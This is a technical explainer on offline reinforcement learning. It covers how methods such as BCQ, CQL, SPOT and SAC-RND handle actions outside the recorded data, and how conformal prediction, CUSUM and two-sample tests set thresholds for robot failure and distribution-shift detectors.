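These errors can go in either direction, but taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is 0, but the largest of the ten is 1.54 on average. If rewards are always zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and every backup adds fresh errors of the same size, the largest estimate averages 1.54 after the first backup and 1.54 + 0.99 × 1.54 = 3.06 after the second, and it approaches 1.54 / (1 − 0.99) = 154. A real network's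 errors are not independent, so its values may grow more slowly or much faster.

The action with the highest estimated value also tends to be one the data do not support. If the recordings cover only one of the ten actions and its estimate is exact, one of the other nine will have the highest estimate unless all nine are underestimated, which has a probability of (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%.

An agent that can act will try an action whose value it overestimates, get a lower reward than estimated and correct the estimate. An offline algorithm cannot make this correction because it cannot try the action. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of an algorithm on the same data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One copy collected the data while the other only learned from them, and the copy that only learned did much worse in every trial. When another copy learned from a million steps of expert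 data, it soon chose actions the expert never took, and it failed.

A common precaution is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a Hopper dataset. The predicted value exceeded the true one by 26 trillion with two networks, and still by 885,000 with 20.

### Modeling what the data contain

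The *behavior policy* β is whatever policy produced the recordings. A *support constraint* allows only actions with β(a | s) > ε, so −log β(a | s) serves as a novelty score and −log ε as its threshold. For one state of the lander, invented numbers might look like this:

| Action | β(a \| s) | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 10 |
| Main engine | 0.25 | 12 |
| Left engine | 0.04 | 11 |
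| Right engine | 0.01 | 40 |

With ε = 0.02, the backup uses the main engine's value of 12. With ε = 0.005, it uses 40, which could reflect a better action or an extrapolation error.

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, avoids computing β. A variational autoencoder trained on the recordings generates n actions for a state, a second network adjusts each one by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is imitation learning, and with large values of both it is close to ordinary Q-learning. BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in all their tests. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that a version for discrete actions also beat earlier algorithms on Atari games.

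SPOT, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, estimates the density β with an autoencoder and adds it to the policy's loss:

loss = −Q(s, π(s)) − λ · log β(π(s) | s)

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses. To isolate the detector's effect, Wu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a single Gaussian per state. Scores fell, especially on recordings that mix two policies, which a single Gaussian fits badly. A more exact estimate of the autoencoder's density did not raise scores further.

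SPOT's penalty favors common actions over rarer ones that are also supported, so it is not a true threshold. In the table, the penalty for the main engine is higher than the penalty for doing nothing by λ · log(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03λ. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows why a preference for common actions can hurt. Recorded behavior may vary a lot in some states and hardly at all in others, so a policy needs to be free to depart from it by different amounts in different states. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when good actions are rare, such penalties can keep the policy choosing common but poor ones. Its method models the support with a diffusion model and rewards the policy only for staying inside that support.

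### Lowering the values directly

Kumar and colleagues' *conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, needs no model of β. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss for Q:

α · (log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded))

The largest Q-value dominates the logarithm, so the penalty mainly lowers that value and raises the recorded action's value. Suppose a state has two actions, a recorded one with Q = 1 and an unrecorded one with Q = 5. The penalty raises the recorded action's value and lowers the unrecorded action's value, each with a strength of 0.98α. If the two Q-values are swapped, the strength is only 0.02α.

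Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, although the proof doesn't cover deep networks in general. In their tests on three Hopper datasets, the estimates were 7 to 43 too low. Without the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions, they were 23 to 157 too low. When the recordings mixed random and expert behavior, CQL scored 110.5 on Hopper and the next best method scored 11.1, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

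CQL prevents overestimation but doesn't produce a usable novelty score, because a low Q-value after training could mean either that an action is unfamiliar or that the data show it to be bad.

### A novelty bonus with its sign reversed

Agents that explore often receive a bonus b(s, a) for trying something new. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, subtract this bonus instead. Subtracting it from the recorded reward would achieve almost nothing, because recorded pairs are familiar and their bonus is near zero. The penalty has to apply to the next action, where the overestimates enter:

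r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)), with a′ chosen by the policy

Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of a second, randomly initialized network. They concluded that the prediction error didn't separate recorded actions from others well enough, and used an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got the opposite result. On recordings of a simulated walker, the error separated recorded actions from random and slightly altered ones about as well as 25 Q-networks did. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than the random network, which may have made it too small to learn the familiar data. They could not confirm this because the published settings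 were incomplete.

Good detection still didn't produce a good policy. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the Q-function and trained a policy mainly to minimize the bonus. The policy should have copied the recorded actions, but its bonus stayed high and its actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones. The random network had received state and action as one list of numbers. When it instead computed features from the action and used the state to scale and shift them, the policy learned to copy the recorded actions. Detection only requires ranking actions correctly, but training also requires gradients that move the policy toward familiar actions. In a small two-dimensional example, the first design's gradients did this only when the policy was already close to those actions, while the second design's did so everywhere.

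The resulting method, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 over 18 locomotion datasets. CQL averaged 73.6, and a method with up to 50 Q-networks also reached 85.2. On six of these datasets, SAC-RND's average ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 when only the way the predictor combines state and action was changed. Nikulin and colleagues used that comparison to choose their final design, so the 85.2 average may slightly overstate its performance.

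*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that a successor to SAC-RND scores 32.7 on Hopper data from a random policy, compared with 19.6 for SAC-RND. But the 19.6 comes from a later paper by SAC-RND's developers, who had first reported 31.3 on the same data, so most of this gain may reflect unstable training.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

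The methods so far evaluate new actions only in recorded states. A learned model of the environment can also simulate states that the data don't contain, but a policy may then exploit the model's mistakes. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracts the model's uncertainty u from the simulated reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. Suppose a safe plan earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and another earns 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 but has an uncertainty of 3 at the middle step. With λ = 1, MOPO values the second plan at 7 − 3 = 4 and ranks it above the safe plan. MOReL with a threshold of 2 would end the second plan's rollout at the middle step.

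Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return if u is at least as large as the model's error. In practice, nobody knows that error, so MOPO instead uses the spread of outcomes its networks predict. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this spread as a measure of randomness in the environment, which need not rise where data are missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalizes epistemic uncertainty instead, and applies this to real robots.

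MOPO can also be too cautious or poorly tuned. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), it often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert behavior.

### Policies that stay inside the support

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still names overestimating the value of actions outside the data's support as the field's main challenge. *ReFORM* (2026) responds by building the constraint into the policy, so training needs neither a penalty nor a threshold. It first trains a *flow policy*, which turns random noise into an action, to imitate the recordings. A second network then learns which noise to feed the flow, within fixed bounds, so that it produces the better actions it has learned. Unlike a single Gaussian, a flow can represent two separate choices, such as passing a pillar on the left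 or on the right.

The guarantee depends on how well the flow imitates the data. A flow is continuous, so if it maps one connected region of noise to both "left" and "right", some noise in that region must produce an action between the two, such as driving at the pillar. Random noise would rarely produce such an action, but a network that searches for high Q-values could find it if its Q-value is too high.

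### How far beyond the data can a policy go?

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual argument for a support constraint, that nobody can reliably assess actions outside the data's support. Some methods are stricter and use only recorded actions in their backups. The best known, IQL, avoids extrapolation error but can't discover a better action that is missing from the data.

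Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy can safely go slightly beyond the data. If Q changes smoothly, training on one action also moves the estimates for very similar actions in roughly the right direction. Their method, DMG, mixes two maxima in the target:

r + γ · [λ · max over nearby actions + (1 − λ) · max over recorded actions]

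If nearby actions lie within a distance d of recorded ones and Q changes by at most K per unit of distance, the extra overestimation is at most λ · d · K · γ / (1 − γ). With d = 0.1, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 99 for λ = 1 and about 25 for λ = 0.25. Smoothness is a strong assumption in some states, such as just above the pad, where a slightly shorter burn can turn the lander's touchdown into a crash.

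The table compares average scores from three studies. The locomotion column covers the same nine datasets for three simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must combine pieces of recorded routes to reach a goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

| Method | Treatment of unsupported actions | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Imitation | Copies the recordings | 51.9 | 15.3 |
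| IQL | Uses only recorded actions in backups | 76.9 | 65.4 |
| CQL | Lowers their values | 77.6 | 36.3 |
| SPOT | Penalizes low density | 85.9 | 59.9 |
| DMG | Allows nearby actions | 89.6 | 73.2 |
| SAC-RND | Subtracts a novelty bonus | 91.4 | 76.6 |

SAC-RND is built on SAC, so the difference between those two rows is the clearest sign of how much the penalty contributes. Small differences between the other rows mean little because the studies trained and tuned their methods differently, and the AntMaze scores for SAC and SAC-RND come from older versions of the datasets. Wu and colleagues also chose SPOT's penalty strength by testing policies in the simulator, which an engineer with only recorded data could not do.

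Mao and colleagues' strongest evidence for DMG comes from adding it to two methods that use only recorded actions. Across the nine locomotion datasets, one method's total score rose from 725 to 793 and the other's from 748 to 804. Most of the gain came from recordings of mediocre policies. Where the data included expert behavior, one of the two methods got slightly worse. Raising λ toward 1 also made the Q-values grow and, in several runs, diverge, which supports keeping λ lower.

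These results are stronger evidence against using only recorded actions than against support constraints. A behavior policy with some randomness could easily have taken an action close to a recorded one, so many of DMG's nearby actions may lie inside the support. The main disagreement is over actions the behavior policy would never take, and these benchmarks don't test those separately.

### Using the detector at deployment

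Most of these detectors operate during training. SPOT's finished policy, for instance, runs without its density model. An engineer could keep the detector and use it to block actions at run time, but that would be a different task from the one it had in training.

During training, every state used in the backups comes from the recordings, so only the action can be unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues point out that the policy may still reach unfamiliar states once it runs. A model of β can't flag these states, because its action probabilities add up to 1 in every state, even unfamiliar ones. If the lander is upside down for the first time, the model might still give the main engine a probability of 0.9, and the support test would accept that action. The detector needs a score that covers the state as well as the action, such as MOPO's uncertainty, the random-network error for the pair (s, a),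 or the diffusion score that Barkley and colleagues compute for whole transitions. Nikulin and colleagues tested their score only on altered actions in recorded states, so it is still unclear how well it works for unfamiliar states.

The policy was also trained to lower the detector's score. If the detector wrongly accepts some action, training may have steered the policy toward that action, so a separate detector is the better check here too.

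A false alarm during training makes the policy choose a different action, whereas at deployment it may stop the robot. In an unfamiliar state, the data may not support any action, so even the most familiar one may be unsafe.

If the agent can keep learning after deployment, some unfamiliar actions become worth trying, because the results correct its estimates of their value. Wu and colleagues tested this in AntMaze, a simulated task where failed attempts do no physical damage. They gradually reduced SPOT's penalty on unfamiliar actions to a fifth of its strength over a million further steps, and the average success rate rose from 61% to 95%.

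## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does a guarantee promise?

A detector needs a threshold before it can stop a robot or block an action. In the lander tests, the rule for setting the threshold affected how late the alarms came. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold so that the false alarm rate has a proven limit. The proof holds for any novelty score and any distribution of familiar data, but the guarantee covers less than some papers claim.

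### A p-value from ranks

Suppose the calibration set has n scores and a new input has the score s. Its *conformal p-value* is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α, where α is the false alarm rate the engineer will accept. At α = 0.05, this input triggers an alarm.

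The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If no scores tie, a familiar input's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores. If it is the k-th highest, p = k/(n + 1). The chance of a false alarm is the number of ranks k that are at most α(n + 1), divided by n + 1, which can't exceed α. With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, a score in the top five of 100 raises an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. Ties can only raise p, so they can't make false alarms more likely.

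The calibration data must be separate from the training data. A network often gives its training examples unusually low novelty scores, so a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms.

The proof doesn't require the score to measure novelty. Random scores also produce valid p-values, but at a threshold of 0.05 they would flag 5% of inputs, whether familiar or unfamiliar.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) computes this p-value for each short sequence of actions that a robot's policy proposes, using expert actions as calibration data. The system corrects a proposal if p ≤ α and otherwise executes it unchanged. α limits how often the system would alter an expert's actions, but not how often it executes a bad proposal.

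### One calibration set, many inputs

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines what this means for someone who has only one. The false alarm rate for a given calibration set is fixed but unknown, and across calibration sets it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, the actual rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 10% for about 2.5% of them. More scores narrow the spread, but low target rates require many scores. Even with 1,600, the actual rate can be 1.5% when the target is 1%.

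*Calibration-conditional* p-values give a stronger guarantee. The engineer chooses the probability, such as 90%, that the calibration set will be one for which the false alarm limit holds at every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues raise each p-value to allow for a calibration set that happens to be unrepresentative. With 1,000 scores, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Raising the p-values makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs.

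Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. The correlation between the p-values of any two familiar inputs is only 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration scores, but its effect grows as more p-values are combined. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. When it combines three times as many p-values as there are calibration scores, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20%.

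The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* still limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, under this dependence. This limit matters most when unfamiliar inputs are rare. The procedure sorts m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k smallest. For the p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60 with α = 0.1, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so it flags the first three.

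Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, again on average over calibration sets. They tested a version that also estimates the share of familiar inputs, with a target of 20%:

| Data | p-values | Average false discovery rate | Rate exceeded by a tenth of calibration sets | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | Ordinary | 19% | 23% | 68% |
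| Credit card fraud | Calibration-conditional | 16% | 20% | 61% |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 20% | 27% | 42% |
| Handwritten digits | Calibration-conditional | 5% | 17% | 10% |

The stronger guarantee barely reduced detections on the fraud data but eliminated most of them on the digits. Detecting rare anomalies also requires many calibration scores. To flag ten unfamiliar inputs among 1,000 at α = 0.1, the procedure needs ten p-values of at most 0.001, which are impossible with fewer than 999 calibration scores. It also needs all the p-values before it can flag any input, so it suits reviewing the day's flights better than making decisions in mid-air.

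### From steps to rollouts

A lander's detector computes a score at every step. If each step of a normal 500-step flight has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Real scores are correlated, so false alarms cluster and fewer flights have one, but we can't calculate how many from the rate per step alone. Dividing a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm per flight evenly among the steps would be safe, but it would allow each step only a 0.01% chance. A p-value that small requires at least 9,999 calibration flights.

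A better solution is to reduce each flight to its highest score. Steps within a flight depend on one another, but whole flights can be exchangeable. The detector raises an alarm during a flight exactly when the flight's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the ranking proof applies to flights. To keep the share of normal flights with a false alarm at or below δ, the engineer sorts the n flights' highest scores in ascending order and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

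With 50 flights and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th-smallest of the flights' highest scores, which limits false alarms to 5/51, or 9.8%, of flights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a threshold at the plain 90% quantile of these highest scores. With 50 flights, that could mean the 45th score, which raises the limit to 6/51, or 11.8%.

With fifty flights, the limit can't be below 1/51, about 2%, because even if the threshold is the highest of the fifty scores, a new flight has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) used only ten rollouts for each real-robot task, so its limit can't be below 1/11, about 9%.

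### Thresholds that change over time

Many scores rise or fall during a normal rollout. Suppose the lander's score is usually about 2 early in a flight, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 6 later, with a standard deviation of 1. A constant threshold has to be around 9 to avoid false alarms late in the flight. An early score of 5 would then not raise an alarm, although it is six standard deviations above normal.

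Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed a conformal method for whole curves that solves this problem. In the one-sided form that suits alarms, it works as follows:

1. Split the calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. Use one group to compute the average score μ(t) and the spread σ(t) at each time t.
3. For each rollout in the other group, find the largest value of (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t) over the whole rollout.
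4. Choose a cutoff k from these values by the same ranking rule as before.
5. Raise an alarm when s(t) exceeds μ(t) + kσ(t).

With k = 3, the lander's threshold is 3.5 early in the flight and 9 later, so the early score of 5 raises an alarm. The false alarm limit still covers the whole flight, because each rollout again contributes a single number.

Setting a separate threshold for each time step does not achieve this. In simulations by Diquigiovanni and colleagues with 18 curves and a target of 90%, bands made from separate intervals contained an entire new curve only 5% to 41% of the time. The conformal bands did so 90% to 91% of the time.

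Dividing 50 rollouts equally leaves 25 for the ranking, which raises the lowest possible limit from 1/51 to 1/26. Without the split, the ranked rollouts also help to set the average and the spread, so their deviations tend to look smaller than those of a new rollout, and they are no longer exchangeable with it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) keeps the two groups separate, whereas the formulas in *Foresight* (2026) take the average and the cutoff from the same rollouts. The error from reusing rollouts may be small when there are many of them, but the proof no longer applies.

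The source of the calibration rollouts also affects what the guarantee covers. *Robot-WATCHDOG* calibrates on expert demonstrations, so its limit on false alarms applies to new demonstrations. A policy may succeed while moving less smoothly than the expert, and so raise false alarms more often.

### What a guaranteed rate leaves out

Several robot failure detectors use one-sided bands, including those of Römer and colleagues and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). *SAFE* (2025) correctly explains that such a band limits how often a successful rollout raises an alarm. But it describes an alarm as a declaration of failure with "nominal confidence 1−α", which confuses the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm with the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example with rare unfamiliar moments, the false alarm rate was 20%, so that reading implies that 80%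 of alarms were genuine, but only about 4% were.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* makes the bolder claim that its detector has a guaranteed "true positive" rate of 1 − δ for unfamiliar transitions. The detector uses five autoencoders, each of which reconstructs the next state given the current one. To calibrate it, the researchers run the policy in the training environment and sort all the reconstruction errors from lowest to highest. They set the threshold at the error a fraction δ of the way up the list, and the detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above it.

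Every error in that list comes from familiar transitions, so 1 − δ is the share of *familiar* errors at or above the threshold. At δ = 0.05, 95% of familiar errors reach the threshold. Averaged across the five networks, a network's error falls below the threshold on 5% of familiar transitions, so at least one network's error falls below it on no more than 25%. The detector would therefore flag at least 75% of familiar transitions. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed rate brings a high false positive rate.

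The calculation provides a limit for unfamiliar transitions only if their errors are generally at least as large as those of familiar transitions. The calibration doesn't test this assumption, which can be false when, for example, correlated sensor noise makes the next reading easier to predict than usual. The experiments don't test the guarantee because they report only AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The detector did well by that measure, with an AUROC of 0.762 on altered versions of Lunar Lander, compared with 0.657 for DEXTER and 0.648 for PEDM.

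Calibrating the alarm threshold on familiar data alone cannot guarantee a limit on how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will still miss all unfamiliar inputs if they lie in the region it accepts, as they might when the lander's sensors fail and report their training averages.

### Limiting misses requires failures

The ranking argument can limit misses if the calibration data are examples of what the detector must catch. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a system that warns drivers. The system predicts how nearby cars will move and computes a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the closest one. If m dangerous situations have been recorded, a new dangerous situation is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1. A system that gives no warning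 only when the new situation has a safer score than all m recorded ones therefore misses a dangerous situation with a probability of at most 1/(m + 1). A 5% limit needs at least 19 dangerous examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough to keep false alarms low.

This limit is again an average over calibration sets. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, offer one that holds with high probability for the training set the engineer actually has. They run a policy in N environments, label each rollout as a success or a failure, and train networks to predict failure from the robot's camera images. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

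training error + √((KL + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

The KL divergence measures how far training moved the predictor from a starting version chosen without using these environments. With N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and a KL divergence of 50, the second term is about 0.055, so a training error of 5% guarantees a true error below 10.5%.

A limit on total error can hide missed failures. In a toy example by Farid and colleagues, one rollout in eight fails, and the predictor with the lowest total error always predicts success. Its error is 12.5%, but it misses every failure. They therefore derive separate limits for misses and false alarms, and note that the fundamental constraint is the number of examples of the rarer class.

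If a detector catches all of 30 observed failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 9.5% of failures, because a detector with that miss rate would catch all 30 only 5% of the time. If the data contain no failures, the miss rate could be as high as 100%, however many successes the engineer has recorded.

Farid and colleagues could collect many failures because they worked mostly in simulation, where their drone policy crashed in 25% of ordinary obstacle courses. The limit on the predictor's total error was 12.8%, and the measured error was 10.1%. In 30 flights with a real drone, half of them on harder courses, the predictor caught all 11 crashes in advance and raised three false alarms. Catching 11 out of 11 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 24%. The limits apply only to new courses from the same source, so they don't cover crashes caused by a kind of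 obstacle that never appeared in the simulation.

### Dependence over time and a drifting baseline

Luo and colleagues show that a conformal limit can hold for each moment even if the moments depend on one another. Suppose the calibration set contains one short clip from each of many drives. Any single clip from a new drive can be exchangeable with them, although clips from the same drive resemble each other. A miss rate of 5% could then mean missing occasional dangers on many drives, or missing every danger on one drive in 20. Luo and colleagues argue that the difference matters little to a driver who rarely meets danger but more to a company with a large fleet. In two driving datasets, they found that misses were not strongly correlated.

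The limit doesn't hold if the calibration clips all come from a few long drives, because a clip from a new drive isn't exchangeable with them. Even a thousand clips from two drives contain little information about a third.

A drifting baseline breaks exchangeability even when the calibration set is large. Suppose familiar scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If dust, wear or a change of season then shifts all the scores by the same amount, the rates change as follows:

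| Shift in all scores | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 64% |
| 0 | 5% | 91% |
| +0.5 | 13% | 97% |
| +1 | 26% | 99% |

A downward drift is more dangerous than an upward one, which is easy to notice because the robot keeps stopping. During a downward drift, the false alarm rate stays below its limit while the detector misses four times as many unfamiliar inputs.

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set after a shift, which is practical when the method needs only about 50 dangerous examples. Retraining the policy also requires new calibration rollouts, because the new policy visits different states. Updating the threshold automatically from recent data is riskier, because a slowly failing sensor can add faulty readings to the calibration set, and the detector then treats them as normal. Someone therefore has to check that the robot was still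 working properly when it recorded the new data. Engineers also need to detect the drift. A single low p-value is weak evidence of it, but *conformal test martingales* can accumulate the evidence from many low p-values.

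## Can many inputs together reveal a shift that single inputs hide?

Suppose dust on a camera raises every novelty score by 0.2 standard deviations. A random dusty image then scores higher than a random clean one only 56% of the time, an AUROC of 0.56. But averaging more images reduces the random variation in the mean, while the shift stays the same size. The mean of 200 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07 standard deviations, so the dust moves it by 2.8 standard errors. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate rises from 7% for a single image to 88% for the mean of 200.

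The batch version of the typicality test averages likelihoods in this way, so it can detect only shifts that change the average likelihood. *Two-sample tests* check for more general differences between a batch of new inputs and a batch of familiar ones.

### Three ways to compare two batches

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

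k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

This is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The test then computes

MMD² = average k over familiar pairs + average k over new pairs − 2 · average k over mixed pairs

If both batches come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are about as similar as pairs within a batch, and MMD² is near zero. With familiar readings of 0 and 1, new readings of 2 and 3, and σ = 1, the pair within each batch has a similarity of 0.37 and the mixed pairs average 0.10, so MMD² is about 0.53. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference in average value between the two distributions, over all functions of limited size in a space defined by the kernel. MMD can therefore also detect changes in spread or shape.

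The test sets its threshold by shuffling the labels "familiar" and "new" many times and recomputing MMD² each time. It reports a shift if the value for the original labels is among the highest 5%. The toy example has only six possible labelings, and two of them give 0.53, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/3. With five readings of each kind, there are 252 possible labelings, and the p-value can be as low as 0.8%.

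The *classifier two-sample test* takes a batch of familiar inputs and a batch of new ones, trains a network on half of each to tell them apart, and tests it on the remaining halves. If nothing has changed, the network should do no better than chance on average. With 100 held-out inputs, 50 of each kind, 61 correct answers are enough to reject chance performance at the 5% level.

A test that takes less computation uses the classifier already in service. For each class, it compares the probabilities the classifier gives to familiar and new inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of these two sets of probabilities. If 80% of familiar images but only 60% of new ones get a "dog" probability below 0.1, the gap is at least 0.2. With ten classes there are ten tests, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005 to indicate a shift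 at the 5% level.

### How many inputs it takes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes, and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table shows how often each test detected a shift at the 5% level, averaged over all the shifts:

| Test | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
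|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 40% | 45% | 61% | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 22% | 32% | 55% | – |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 11% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

The separate tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, even though the correction for multiple tests is strict. Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on at most 1,000 new images because comparing all pairs becomes computationally demanding. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses an approximation to reduce this computation.

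The averages hide large differences between shifts. The winning test detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 500 for medium shifts and 10,000 for small ones. When only 10% of the images had changed, the test needed 1,000 images to detect the shift about half the time. Pooling is a poor choice in that case because the unchanged images dilute the shift. If one image in ten scores two standard deviations too high, the batch average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations. A threshold on single images would catch 64% of the changed images at a 5% false alarm rate.

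Tests on a classifier's outputs also miss any shift that leaves the distribution of those outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues expect such shifts to be very rare without an adversary. They may be less rare for a policy, and the slippery floor that looks normal is one example.

### Watching a stream

These tests assume that the engineer chooses the batch size in advance and runs the test once. If a monitor repeats the test every day, false alarms add up, as they do when a monitor checks every step of a flight.

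*CUSUM*, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is a running total designed for streams. With scores scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar data, the recursion is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, often half the shift an engineer wants to detect, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. With k = 0.5, the scores 0.4, −1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 give totals of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5. The total climbs from the third score on, even though about 10% of familiar scores are higher than 1.3, the highest of the six. Because the total can't go below zero, a long normal period doesn't delay the next alarm.

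*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticizes classical CUSUM for requiring strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. A *conformal test martingale* needs only exchangeability. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) compute each p-value by ranking the new score among all the scores so far. This makes the p-values independent of one another, unlike conformal p-values that share a fixed calibration set. As long as nothing changes, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

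The monitor then bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1 and, in a simple version, multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each p-value. If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. An engineer can therefore check the capital after every input and stop at any time, and an alarm threshold of 100 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. If the p-values all drop to 0.1, a capital of 1 grows by a factor of 1.4 with each input and passes 100 after 14 inputs.

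The capital tends to shrink while nothing is wrong. After 200 normal inputs, this simple bettor would typically have about 0.0001 left and need 41 such p-values instead of 14. Vovk and colleagues therefore also apply CUSUM to the capital, measuring its growth from its lowest earlier point:

Gₜ = (1.5 − pₜ) · max(1, Gₜ₋₁)

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of c, a false alarm takes at least c inputs on average, but one will eventually occur.

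Vovk and colleagues tested both rules on models that predict the quality of white wine, then switched the data to red wine. With a neural network's signed prediction errors, both rules had a median delay of 55 wines, at thresholds of 100 for the plain capital and 10,000 for CUSUM. With the distance to the nearest training example, which requires no quality ratings, the delay was 29. In some runs, the capital later stopped growing because the ranking included more and more red wines, so new ones no longer looked unusual. If no one acts on an alarm, the signal may therefore fade even though the problem remains.

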